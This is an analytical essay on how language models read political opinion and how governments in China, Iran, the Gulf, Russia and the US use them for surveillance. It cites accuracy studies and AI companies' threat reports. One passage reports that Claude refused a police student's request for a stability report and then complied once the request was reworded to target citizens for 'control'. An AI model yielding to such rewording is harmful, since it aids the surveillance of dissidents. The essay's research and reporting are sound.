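Language models now classify plain political writing accurately enough to give a usable count of who supports what. Researchers usually check this by comparing a model's labels with human labels for the same texts. Models do less well on coded language, which frightened people have good reason to use.

### Plain political language

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was better than either expert coders or paid crowd workers at identifying an American politician's party from a single tweet, without having seen any examples. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) credits this finding to the researcher Petter Törnberg, who could check the answers against the politicians' actual parties.

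Ordinary people arguing about a war are harder to classify. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, on 1,057 Reddit comments about Israel and Gaza. The model had to label each comment pro-Israel, pro-Palestinian or undefined. Its labels matched the human ones 84 per cent of the time with a simple instruction and 87 per cent with a more carefully written one. On a separate set of comments about Donald Trump, it reached 92 per cent. The model put slightly too many comments in the undefined group, which makes a population look more neutral than it is. The researchers then applied their measure to 2.7 million comments, far more than any office of human readers could label.

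Scores were somewhat lower on longer documents. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) tested GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-27B, a Chinese model, on eight policy issues. Both scored 0.81 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of the model's findings that are right) and recall (the share of the real cases that it finds). On average, precision was 77 per cent and recall 88 per cent, so the models overcounted the documents taking a given position by about 14 per cent (0.88 / 0.77 = 1.14). Precision ranged from 85 per cent on environmental protection to 69 per cent on law and order. These models are also small, and larger ones may do better.

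Errors of this size matter less to a mood report than they seem to. Suppose 40 per cent of posts criticise the government, and a model correctly classifies 87 per cent of both critical and other posts. It will correctly label 0.4 × 87 = 34.8 per cent of all posts as critical and wrongly add 0.6 × 13 = 7.8 per cent, so the reported share will be 42.6 per cent. Officials who have labelled a sample by hand know the model's error rates and can recover the true share: (42.6 − 13) / (87 − 13) = 0.4. Even without that correction, a ten-point rise in criticism would still show up clearly, as a rise of 7.4 points.

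The same model overstates rare opinions. If only 2 per cent of posts call for the ruler to go, it will flag 14.5 per cent, and most of the flagged posts will make no such call. These false alarms would be a serious problem for anyone who used the model to pick out individuals. The correction adjusts only for the model's misreading of posts, and does not address the error that arises because some critics never post.

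### Irony and coded Chinese

The correction works only while the model's error rates stay the same, and people can change them by writing differently. *Limitations in cultural context* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several Chinese and international models with native Chinese speakers on 200 words and 225 sentences. The models agreed closely with the speakers on whether a text was positive or negative, and did better than a traditional dictionary of emotional words. But they exaggerated the strength of the feeling, especially in ironic sentences. A report based on such models could therefore be right about how many people are unhappy but wrong about how angry they are. If people began to write more ironically, their feelings might seem to have intensified.

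Deliberately disguised opinions are harder to read. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected Chinese reviews from Google Maps in which customers hid complaints inside nonsense or apparent praise. The title comes from one of these reviews. *Bu hao chi*, Chinese for "not tasty", sounds like *bao chi* when spoken quickly, and *bao chi* can be written with characters that mean "newspaper eat". The complaint is clear to a Chinese reader who says the phrase aloud, but not to a restaurant owner who relies on translation software.

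Of the 7,744 reviews in the collection, 900 contained coded language. The models received a definition and some examples, and had to classify each review as containing coded language or not.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

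Noticing disguised language is easier than identifying its type. When DeepSeek also had to name the type of disguise, its F1 score was 0.74 for complete gibberish but only 0.47 for ordinary phrases that sound like something else, such as "fried chicken" for "super". Those phrases were the most common type, and they are the best disguise because they look like normal text.

The test was easier than a monitoring office's job in one way, because the models were told to look for codes. It also had nothing to do with politics, and the reviewers may have feared an angry owner but not the police. Political codes probably change faster, because censors are trying to break them.

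Coded language may hardly affect a mood report in quiet times. Wan and colleagues found it in only 19 of 5,391 ordinary restaurant reviews, or 0.35 per cent, so missing all of them would barely change the average. It becomes dangerous when many people start using it at once. Suppose, in the earlier example, a crackdown raises the true share of critical posts from 40 to 50 per cent but leads so many critics to use irony and code that the model now detects only 67 per cent of critical posts. It will report 0.5 × 67 + 0.5 × 13 = 40 per cent. Criticism will seem to have fallen, because the earlier report was 42.6 per cent. An official who corrects the new figure with the old error rates will get 36.5 per cent, which is even further from the true 50.

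Officials could catch this by having people label new posts every few weeks. The labelers would need to know the latest slang and not be afraid to write down what it means.

### Writing the whole report

Producing a mood report requires classifying posts and then writing up the results. In *OPOR-Bench*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could write the kind of online opinion report that Chinese agencies buy. Their dataset covers 463 crises in 108 countries, with 8,842 news articles and 185,554 posts from X. For each crisis, five models had to write a title, a summary, a timeline of public attention, an account of what people and institutions were saying, and advice on how to respond.

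GPT-4o scored the reports from 1 to 5 on 15 criteria. Its scores correlated fairly well (0.69) with those of three human experts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 3.71, and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 3.52. All five models are now old, so these scores are best read as a minimum.

The models had to date three phases in each timeline: when public attention was building, when it peaked and when it declined. They did this badly, with an average score of about 1.25 for getting the dates right. The first phase matters most for early warning. But this failure may be easy to fix, because the human experts found the turning points by looking at a graph of posts over time. A ministry could use an ordinary program to count the posts and ask the model only to explain the result.

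Adding more posts made the models' accounts of public opinion worse. The correlation between the number of posts and the score for that section was −0.44. The problem became marked above about 700 posts, and a government would have millions. The Reddit researchers' approach avoids this problem because their program classifies each comment separately and then adds up the results, so it never has to process all the comments at once.

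The models' advice scored about 4 out of 5, but the score is weak evidence that the advice would work. The experts agreed only moderately with each other about the advice, and GPT-4o's feasibility ratings correlated only weakly with theirs (0.22). The Stasi's reports of 1989 combined good information about discontent with poor advice, and a model with a high score here could do the same.

Yu and colleagues also tried DeepSeek-V3 as the grader. It gave higher scores than GPT-4o did, and on the sections about opinion its scores barely correlated with the experts' (0.13). An office that used such a model to check its reports could accept very poor ones.

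Most of the crises were storms, floods and accidents, and only 22 were political. People posting about a cyclone usually have little reason to hide what they think. The examiners compared the reports with the posts, not with a separate measure of opinion, so a model could score perfectly by accurately summarising posts that misrepresented the public.

### Yang's experiment

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested how fear affects the software. He argues that repression deprives an AI system of the examples it needs to learn from. He called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in an early version of his paper. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces that version's abstract.

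Yang began with 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo. According to Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, they came from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain posts about it. He treated them as a record of what people write when they aren't holding back. To identify the posts that censorship software would flag, he scored them for political sensitivity with a censorship model that a Chinese social media company used.

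He then simulated fear by varying how many people kept quiet about sensitive subjects or wrote something safer, and measured how well a system trained on the resulting posts could identify sensitive ones. The more repression he simulated, the less accurate the system became.

The model did worst in a simulated crisis, when people suddenly wrote what they thought. Suppose people writing freely would produce 1,000 posts demanding an official's resignation, in dozens of phrasings, but fear prevents all but 20. A model then has only those 20 to learn from, and they are probably the most roundabout. When a crisis prompts people to write the other 980, the model will fail to recognise many of them.

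Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that more posts from the same frightened population made hardly any difference. Ten times as many would give the program 200 roundabout demands instead of 20, but still few direct ones. Yang improved accuracy significantly by adding posts from Chinese-language users on Twitter, where Chinese censors couldn't delete anything. But Pluralistic reports that the system remained far less accurate than one trained on the full set of uncensored posts.

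The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence about mood reports. Speech in China was not free early in the pandemic, as the case of the doctor Li Wenliang shows, so some people were probably already careful about what they said. Yang also used another program's output as the standard of truth. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *How Automated Censorship Works in China*, examined a commercial censorship system from a leading Chinese internet company and found a "notable gap" between its decisions and those of human censors.

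The posts came from people who had some reason to be afraid, but Yang decided which of them would fall silent. Real fear might silence different people, or silence them on different subjects.

A more basic limitation is that Yang tested censorship rather than the reading of opinion. Pluralistic describes the experiment as showing that AI would mislead a dictator about the public mood, but the abstract of the later version, Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, claims only that the AI became less accurate at censoring. A censorship program might miss a post because it doesn't recognise a new slogan as forbidden, while a program that summarises opinion could still detect the writer's anger.

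Evidence from Weibo's earlier years also suggests that even crude software can detect unrest. In ProMarket, Qin and colleagues describe using simple keyword counts to predict 545 large protests and strikes in China between 2009 and 2012, a day ahead and with high accuracy. People who want others to join a strike have to use words that strangers will understand. But the study's data end in 2013, and a later, more frightened population might not organise so openly.

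### What changes with models trained on the world's text

The weakness in crises that Yang found mainly affects older classifiers, which learn a task from labelled examples. A large language model can work from a written description of what to look for. GPT-4o mini scored 84 per cent on the Reddit comments with an instruction that contained no examples. Such a model's training data also includes political argument from around the world, including Chinese text written beyond the censors' reach, so it already has much of the help that Yang had to add from Twitter. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, accepts that text from free countries could make AI a better censor.

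That help has limits. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026), an exiled Hong Kong activist, points out that coded speech inside China often looks nothing like what Chinese speakers write abroad. He advises dissidents on Western platforms to write plainly so that censors can't learn the codes from them. He also notes that Chinese platforms still leave ambiguous cases to human reviewers.

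Law may overestimate how long new expressions stay safe. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Users in China soon found that WeChat, the country's main messaging app, would not deliver a joke about Xi and immortality, even in a private message, although nobody had needed to censor that joke before. Officials can add a new term to a filter as soon as they hear of it, if somebody understands it.

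Censorship also affects what language models learn. For *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained older language software on two Chinese encyclopedias, the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia and its government-approved rival, Baidu Baike. The two resulting versions associated words such as "democracy" with quite different adjectives. Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in Chinese Wikipedia, so a model trained on Chinese text will learn from much more of Baidu Baike. Yang found that ChatGPT praised Mao more when asked about him in Chinese than in English. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that governments influence models this way through the media they control.

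A model with slanted opinions can still read other people's opinions correctly. The Chinese model Qwen matched GPT-5.4 mini at identifying stance, although the test used relatively uncontroversial subjects such as environmental protection. The greater risk is that a censored model will leave things out of a summary. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) asked the Chinese model DeepSeek about 646 politically sensitive topics. DeepSeek blocked only 12 outright, but its answers often left out material that appeared in its reasoning, especially when a question mentioned the Chinese government or contained language that might mobilise people. A report on public mood with those omissions would lack the information a nervous ruler most wants.

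For *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex interviewed two scholars who had encountered censorship in DeepSeek. Margaret Roberts found that it refused to analyse some Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. When Jennifer Pan asked it about tickets for a section of the Great Wall, it reached a mention of Mao and deleted the whole conversation. Pan explained that some of this censorship is in the application rather than the model. A security ministry running its own copy would have good reason to remove that layer, and presumably could.

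People can still stay silent or pretend to hold views they don't, whatever model a government uses. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) describes a survey of 523 Chinese social media users in which 90.4 per cent said they censored themselves to some degree. Some protesters against zero-Covid held up blank sheets of paper, which had no text for a model to classify.

A language model may also make a crisis harder to interpret because it classifies posts accurately. In the last section's example, the country was evenly divided, but only 34 per cent of posts were critical because some critics stayed silent and others pretended to be supporters. If critics suddenly lost their fear and posted as freely and honestly as supporters, that share would rise to 50 per cent. A model that classified every post correctly would show a 16-point rise in criticism although nobody had changed their mind.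 The ruler might mistake this long-hidden discontent for a reaction to something he had done that week.

### Inferring what people leave unsaid

A model might work out opinions that people don't state from what they write about other things. Törnberg's test was a simple case of this, since a tweet can reveal a politician's party without naming it. But American politicians want voters to know their views, while people who are hiding theirs try to remove such clues.

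A model also needs to learn which clues go with which hidden opinions, and in a dictatorship the available answers may teach it the wrong associations. In the Chinese surveys of 2020, ethnic minorities appeared more loyal to Xi than the Han majority when asked directly, but less loyal in a list experiment. A model trained on the direct answers would learn to treat minority status as a sign of loyalty, and would then infer support among the people most likely to be pretending.

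Chinese companies already profile people from their writing. Cao and colleagues conclude that the commercial system is best at profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, not at copying human censors' decisions. This makes the system useful to the state, but the finding doesn't show that the profiles capture opinions people have never expressed.

Researchers could check a model's estimates of opinion against list experiments. They would ask the model to infer support for the government in several groups from their posts, then compare its estimates with the list results for the same groups. The comparison would need very large samples because list experiments are imprecise, and it would work only for groups, not for individuals.

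### Simulated respondents

Simulated respondents are language models that answer survey questions while playing people of a given description. A government could use them to ask thousands of questions without approaching anyone. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared GPT-4o mini's answers with a 2022 survey of about 60,000 American adults. The comparison covered 84 questions on political issues and 20 groups defined by race, gender and ideology, for a total of 1,680 combinations.

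In the first of two methods, the model played a member of the group 20 times and gave one answer each time. The answers varied far too little. A ruler who relied on them would underestimate dissent within every group, even if he had the majority view right.

In the second method, the researchers asked the model what percentage of the group would choose each answer. This came closer to the real survey in 77 per cent of the combinations. On average, it brought the group's mean answer closer to the truth by about a tenth of the response scale. The spread of answers was only slightly too wide.

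The test gave the model each group's political leaning, liberal or conservative, which strongly predicts Americans' views on guns or abortion. A ruler who wants to know how many of his people are secretly hostile can't supply that fact, because it is what he is trying to find out. The survey came out in March 2023, and the model's training text ran to October of that year, so the text could also have included the results. Gong and colleagues think this unlikely for the results on these groups, but they can't rule it out.

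The Americans in the survey had little reason to be afraid, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would simulate people who were afraid. A model trained on China's published polls might perfectly reproduce their high figures for trust in the government without being any closer to what people privately think. Communist governments were already worst informed about minorities, and Gong and colleagues cite earlier research in which models also represented minority groups less accurately and tended towards the views of richer, better-educated people.

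Simulated respondents are also limited as a warning system because their answers can't reflect a recent local event, such as a town running out of bread, unless someone supplies that information. A ruler who already has it needs the simulation less.

### AI interviewers

A government could instead use language models to interview real people. One system could hold thousands of conversations at once and ask follow-up questions without showing disapproval. People sometimes tell a computer about drinking or debt that they would be embarrassed to mention to a person, so they might be franker about politics too.

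Removing the human interviewer may reduce embarrassment, but people who fear the state worry about who will read their answers later. Chinese surveys have already removed the interviewer by moving online, although they used fixed questions rather than AI. When asked directly, almost as many people said they trusted the national government in Nicholson and Huang's 2018 online survey as in the face-to-face survey of 2012–13. The comparison is rough because the samples and years differ, but it gives no sign that people were much more candid online.

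A conversation with an AI interviewer also protects people less than a list experiment does, because it would produce a full transcript of what each person said. An interviewer that was better at getting people to open up would put them in more danger.

An AI interviewer might do better with questions that are safe to answer. Bulgarians wrote to the authorities about flats and pensions because they wanted something, and people might talk to an AI that asked about the local clinic and passed on complaints for the same reason. To test this fairly, researchers could randomly assign people in a repressive country to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a list experiment, and ask all of them about the clinic and the leader. If the AI drew out more complaints about the clinic but the same praise for the leader, it would be useful for fixing grievances but no better at measuring loyalty. The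 researchers would have to keep the transcripts from the government to make the test safer, but this would also make it less like the system a ruler would run.

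## Language models in government monitoring today

Several governments already use language models to read what people write and to draft reports about it. The finished reports stay secret, as the SD's did until the Allies captured them. The public evidence comes mainly from leaked files, procurement notices, vendors' advertising and user accounts that AI companies have banned. A leaked file can show what somebody built without showing who used it, and advertising mostly shows what vendors want customers to believe.

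### The leaked dataset of 2025

In 2025 a security researcher known as NetAskari found an unprotected database on a server run by Baidu, the Chinese search company. According to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025), the database held 300 gigabytes of data, with 133,000 pieces of content and instructions for classifying them. The latest entries were from December 2024.

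The instructions told a language model to act as "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and sort each article into one of 38 categories, so that opinion monitoring services could use the results. Military matters, social developments and current political affairs had the highest priority. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, pasted the instructions and a news article into Baidu's chatbot. The chatbot returned a category in a format other software could read, so the job didn't require a specially built model.

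The purpose of the job is less clear. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* treats the system as a tool for finding posts to suppress. The examples include a business owner's complaint that local police were extorting money, and an anecdote about the loss of power built around the idiom "When the tree falls, the monkeys scatter". But the same labels could help an analyst choose items for a bulletin or a developer train another model. Colville thinks the purpose remains unclear and suspects that Baidu was involved. TechCrunch points out, however, that all kinds of organisations store data on Baidu's servers, so the dataset's presence there doesn't show who built it.

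The system was poorly suited to tracking the public mood because its labels recorded what an article was about, not whether its author or readers supported the government. An official could have learned that articles on labour disputes had doubled without learning whose side people took. The collection also mixed state announcements with commentary from private accounts, so the count for a subject would rise if propaganda offices published more about it. The subject labels were inconsistent too, since articles about officials sentenced for corruption appeared under both social developments and political affairs.

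### GoLaxy and its competitors

GoLaxy, the Beijing company that was already selling monitoring software in 2009, is easier to study because researchers at Vanderbilt University found and archived its internal documents. Ohlberg compared the documents with company websites and public contracts. GoLaxy grew out of a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and its chairman is also deputy director of one of the academy's institutes.

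GoLaxy advertises that adding AI products from DeepSeek has made its opinion monitoring more effective, but no published test supports this. Its internal documents are more believable, particularly where they are unflattering, as when they describe trouble creating fake people on Facebook and a shortage of money. They also show the company experimenting with systems that write comments, repost and "like" without a human operator. As of April 2026, Ohlberg judged that such systems were still mostly in testing and that most products on the market depended on human staff.

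Procurement records show that government offices buy from many vendors, often local ones, so the leaders are unlikely to get a single national reading of opinion from the commercial market. They would have to commission one separately or combine thousands of reports that each office had ordered about itself. The records are least complete for the most important buyers, so outsiders know more about the reports a hospital reads than about those Xi Jinping reads. TRS, a listed company, names the Ministry of State Security as a customer, but security and military bodies seldom disclose the details of what they buy.

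Many of these vendors sell fake or organised commenting as well as monitoring, and the Communist Youth League has a network of 20 million part-time volunteers who post in support of the party. A vendor could leave its own client's commenters out of its count of public opinion, but with so many competing firms, it would struggle to recognise those working for anyone else.

### Minority languages

Communist governments have usually known least about their ethnic minorities, and language models could help with part of that problem. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans, 6 million Mongolians and 1.7 million Koreans. These groups are too small to interest commercial developers, and DeepSeek and other leading Chinese models handle their languages poorly. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the state is paying to make models better at these languages.

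In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models in all four languages. Its website describes plans for a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" to track topics, analyse sentiment across text, pictures and video, and give early warning. In June 2025 the Lhasa city government announced a project to develop and promote Tibetan models. That September, China Mobile's Tibet branch published a procurement notice seeking a contractor to move a Tibetan model onto new servers, which is good evidence that such a model exists. The laboratory's platform may be only a research goal, although Ryan and colleagues conclude that the government is already testing some systems of this kind.

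A working Uyghur model would remove the need to find enough trusted people who read Uyghur, but it wouldn't make Uyghurs more candid. In Xinjiang, the authorities have detained large numbers of them and required residents to install surveillance apps on their phones, so even a perfect reading of what they write would probably turn up little except caution and praise. The model might be more informative about the million or more Uyghur speakers in Central Asia and Turkey. The laboratory appears to have them in mind too, since it plans to cover countries along China's Belt and Road trade routes.

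### People still check the results

Ryan and colleagues also looked at more than 100 Chinese job advertisements for online censors and found that AI now does much of the censoring, but that companies still hire people for cultural and political judgement. Law's March 2026 essay for the Carnegie Endowment describes the same division of labour in internet surveillance systems that China exports. Leaked material shows that AI flags suspicious users and traffic, and that human analysts then review the alerts and adjust the system's sensitivity.

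Law thinks it is still unclear whether AI has reduced the cost of "stability maintenance", the party's term for preventing unrest. He cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on this in 2019, about 12 per cent more than its official military budget. That figure predates the current models, so it is only a baseline. He also expects human reviewers to be a weak point during unrest, when doubtful posts would suddenly increase and a government short of money might not have enough staff to read them.

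### What officials typed into American chatbots

AI companies can see what their users ask for, so they can learn about monitoring work that outsiders rarely see. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes the company's bans on users who seemed to have links to Chinese government bodies. One wanted project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan X, Facebook and other sites for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. Neither used ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government had used either tool.

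OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users whose requests were closer to mood reporting. They asked for assessments of the risk to public opinion from protests, school bullying, petitioning, traffic enforcement and crowds in Shanghai. They also asked ChatGPT to outline a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse them and send warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data. The users wrote like people in China's public security system, but OpenAI couldn't establish where they worked.

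The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) went further, because the users had made the company's model, Claude, part of their daily work or had used it to build their software.

| Operation | What Claude did | What it produced | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion briefings, China | Scored and rewrote 15 to 30 or more articles a day | Briefings for officials | A contractor with government clients (medium confidence) |
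| City cyber police, China | Ran a monitoring system and queried a government database | Daily reports on sensitive incidents | Probably a municipal police unit |
| Religious affairs, China | Translated and summarised sources | Files on clergy and believers | A group aligned with the government |
| Commercial platform, Persian Gulf | Sorted posts by the writer's group, place and politics | Briefings in Arabic with sentiment scores | The surveillance vendor S2T, or someone acting for it |
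| Security units, Iran | Analysed 155,216 tweets and wrote software | A list of 39 opposition accounts | Paramilitary and domestic security bodies (high confidence) |
| Phone surveillance, Mali | Designed and wrote the software | A platform that compiles files on phone users | Probably a consultant to state intelligence |

The Chinese opinion briefings come closest to the traditional mood report, but they drew on only thirty articles a day, and much of the material was foreign news coverage. One person could read that much, so the contractor mainly saved labour on translating, rewriting and formatting. Claude also had to follow wording rules, such as changing "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities" and putting quotation marks around "human rights violations". Officials could still learn what critics were saying, but in terms that dismissed it. The Stasi's analysts had a similar problem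 when they couldn't write that people wanted to "emigrate" to West Germany. Using a model doesn't remove an official vocabulary if the instructions require one, and the model may apply it more consistently than a tired analyst would.

The cyber police unit was watching people inside China. It used Claude to collect material through a web browser, search the government's records and send daily reports to supervisors. In a linked case, a police academy student used Claude to pick out ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from petitioning, summoning them for questioning or watching their movements. Claude had refused an earlier request for a weekly stability report, but complied when the student reworded it. Petitioners voluntarily tell the government about their grievances, so a system that helps police stop them makes the government less informed.

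The platform for the Persian Gulf did try to measure opinion. Its developer gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each writer's location, political leanings and social group, such as urban, clerical or military, with a confidence rating for each answer. The briefings broke sentiment down by Gulf nationality and suggested arguments to counter it. The project was still a pilot when Anthropic banned the account in June 2026. The developer had also prepared more than 255 fake accounts and used Claude to write posts for invented people on both sides of Iranian politics. If the accounts had been used, other monitoring systems might have counted them as real people.

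Most of the operations in the table produced files on individuals rather than a picture of the public mood. This is partly because a company's investigators can more easily recognise abuse in a request to profile a dissident than in a request to summarise complaints about buses. Anthropic also chose notable cases rather than typical ones.

The threat reports also miss most Chinese use of AI. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so users there have to disguise their location, while officials can run Chinese models on their own computers. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that some users moved to open-source models after the company's safeguards hindered them. In Mali the state deployed its platform with a local model, so banning the consultant's account did not stop it.

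Klein thinks AI has made surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments watch. One example is the Chinese religious affairs unit, which once had many teams of analysts. According to Anthropic, a single office now uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. This saves a lot of labour, but nobody outside the unit can say how many of the investigations are accurate or whether anyone reads them.

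### Surveillance and the uprising in Iran

Iran had invested heavily in surveillance before January 2026, when it faced its largest protests since the 1979 revolution. After the 2022 protests, which began over the compulsory headscarf, the authorities installed AI street cameras to detect women with uncovered hair. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) write in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that women kept defying the rule in public, and that the cameras could not stop millions of people from protesting across all 31 provinces.

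The regime survived by using extreme violence. Its forces fired live ammunition, and it brought in foreign Shia militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian think the death toll may have exceeded 30,000, though this is very hard to verify.

The uprising shows that a country full of cameras can still have a mass revolt, but it isn't a fair test of mood reporting. A camera can detect an uncovered head, but not how many people are angry about prices or would join a march. No public document shows whether Iran's leaders were taken by surprise or had good warnings from other sources and found nothing to offer the protesters.

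The two Iranian units that Anthropic caught monitored opinion to find individual people. One had seven departments and offices across the provinces, and claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. It asked Claude to look for opposition sentiment in a large collection of tweets and identified 39 accounts to watch. Both units sent information to a shared system called Arman, where a person's file listed their beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab for "action".

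If two million people protested, 6,388 profiles would cover at most one protester in 300. Other agencies must have had their own files, and files can help police make arrests after a protest. But the regime couldn't have stopped a revolt of that size by detaining the people on one unit's list. Its survival fits Gehlbach and colleagues' account of the harshest regimes, which can last by force even when poorly informed.

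### Russia

The Kremlin's best-documented secret mood reports are ordinary opinion polls. The Federal Protective Service, which guards the president, commissions them for internal use. In November 2022 the exiled news site Meduza published results from one, which found that 55 per cent of Russians favoured peace talks with Ukraine and 25 per cent wanted to continue the war. The Levada Center, an independent pollster, had published almost the same figures a month earlier, 57 and 27 per cent. Keeping the survey secret evidently hadn't produced a very different result, which makes sense, because respondents can't tell whether a pollster plans to publish. Vladimir Putin continued the war even though both polls showed a majority for peace talks.

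There is no good public evidence that a language model writes mood reports for Putin. Russia's known AI systems find banned material and identify particular people. The internet regulator announced in 2023 that it had started using a program called Oculus to find such material in images and videos. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six state AI systems, including Sfera, which recognises faces in the Moscow metro. A surveillance system in the metro identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone in 2019, and he later won a case against Russia at the European Court of Human Rights.

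### The United States

American agencies have used AI to look for opinions too, though the documented cases also concern individuals. In March 2025, State Department officials told reporters that they would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. They argued that ignoring publicly available information would be negligent. Such a program only needs to classify each person's stance, and its mistakes harm the people it misclassifies.

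The following month, Reuters reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to monitor staff, including by looking for language hostile to Trump or Musk. The agency replied that it was looking at AI to improve its administration, but was not using it to make personnel decisions with Musk's team. It did not directly say whether anyone was monitoring staff messages. The report relied on anonymous sources, so the monitoring may have been more limited than managers feared, or may never have happened.

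Either way, the warning could have changed how people wrote. If employees believed it, they would keep complaints out of their emails, and anyone who later searched those emails for discontent would find less of it. The dictator's dilemma can therefore arise in an elected government's agencies, wherever staff think their superiors will punish them for what they write.

### Has any ruler acted on such a report?

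No public source shows that a report written by a language model changed a ruler's decision. In the best-documented cases, the evidence stops well below the level of the ruler. The Chinese cyber police sent their reports to supervisors, and the opinion briefings went to officials whom Anthropic couldn't name. The Iranian units responded to requests from senior officials, but nobody has published what those officials did with the answers.

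No public record shows an order that cited an AI-written briefing, or a budget that changed soon after one arrived. Such evidence would be the modern equivalent of the officials' handwritten notes in the Smolensk archive. Nor has anyone published a comparison of any of these systems with an independent measure of public opinion, so their accuracy is also unknown.

The lack of evidence is only a weak reason to think that no such decisions have been made. The systems are new, and governments keep these kinds of records secret for decades. Researchers know what Mielke sent to Krenz in October 1989 only because the East German state collapsed and its archives opened.

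### What people tell chatbots

AI companies hold a record of opinion that the Stasi could not have collected. People ask chatbots about their debts, illnesses and marriages, and some presumably say what they think of their government. Because they write to get help rather than to impress an audience, their messages are more like a letter asking for a flat than a social media post.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on covert campaigns against dissidents. From these reports, OpenAI learned of an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and its investigators then found matching hashtags and posts online. If someone doing secret work will paste such material into a foreign company's chatbot, ordinary users probably reveal a good deal too.

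Companies can read these conversations in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence* explains that investigators review activity that the company's detection tools or outside partners have flagged. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which also covers how the company handles legal requests, reports that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025. A legal request for one suspect's records would tell a government about that person but very little about the public mood.

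Methods for summarising millions of conversations already exist. In December 2024 Anthropic researchers published one called Clio, designed to show how people use Claude without anyone having to read individual chats. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio groups similar descriptions together, and a model gives each group a title and a summary. Clio then discards groups that contain too few people and arranges the rest into broader topics. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, it recovered the right topics 94 per cent of the time.

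With different instructions, the same steps could produce a report on public mood. A government that controlled a chatbot company could ask for complaints by region instead of how people use the product, and could remove the privacy rules. There is no public evidence that any government receives such summaries.

Summaries of chatbot conversations would also be less representative of the public than the number of conversations suggests. Coding was one of the most common uses that Clio found, and people who use a chatbot for programming differ from the rest of the population in age, education and income. Meng's formula applies to chatbot users as it does to people who post on social media. Users might also become less candid if they learned that officials were reading the summaries.

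## False alarms, filtered reports and rulers who reject bad news

Informers and clerks made many mistakes, so software can improve on them without being very accurate. How much its mistakes matter depends on whether a government wants to identify suspects or gauge the public mood.

### Ten thousand innocent suspects

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that rulers face an unavoidable "calibration dilemma". A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for how suspicious a person must look before it flags them. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, who then have a new reason to resent the government. A higher threshold harms fewer innocent people but misses more opponents.

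The dilemma is worst when real threats are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a threat, and the system is right 99 per cent of the time about both threats and innocent people. A scan of a million people will catch 99 of the 100 threats. It will also flag 1 per cent of the 999,900 innocent people, or 9,999. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people flagged will be a threat.

A second check of everybody on the list, just as accurate as the first and with independent mistakes, would leave 98 threats and about 100 innocents. About half of those still listed would then be real threats, and a third check of the same kind would raise the share to 99 per cent. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic.

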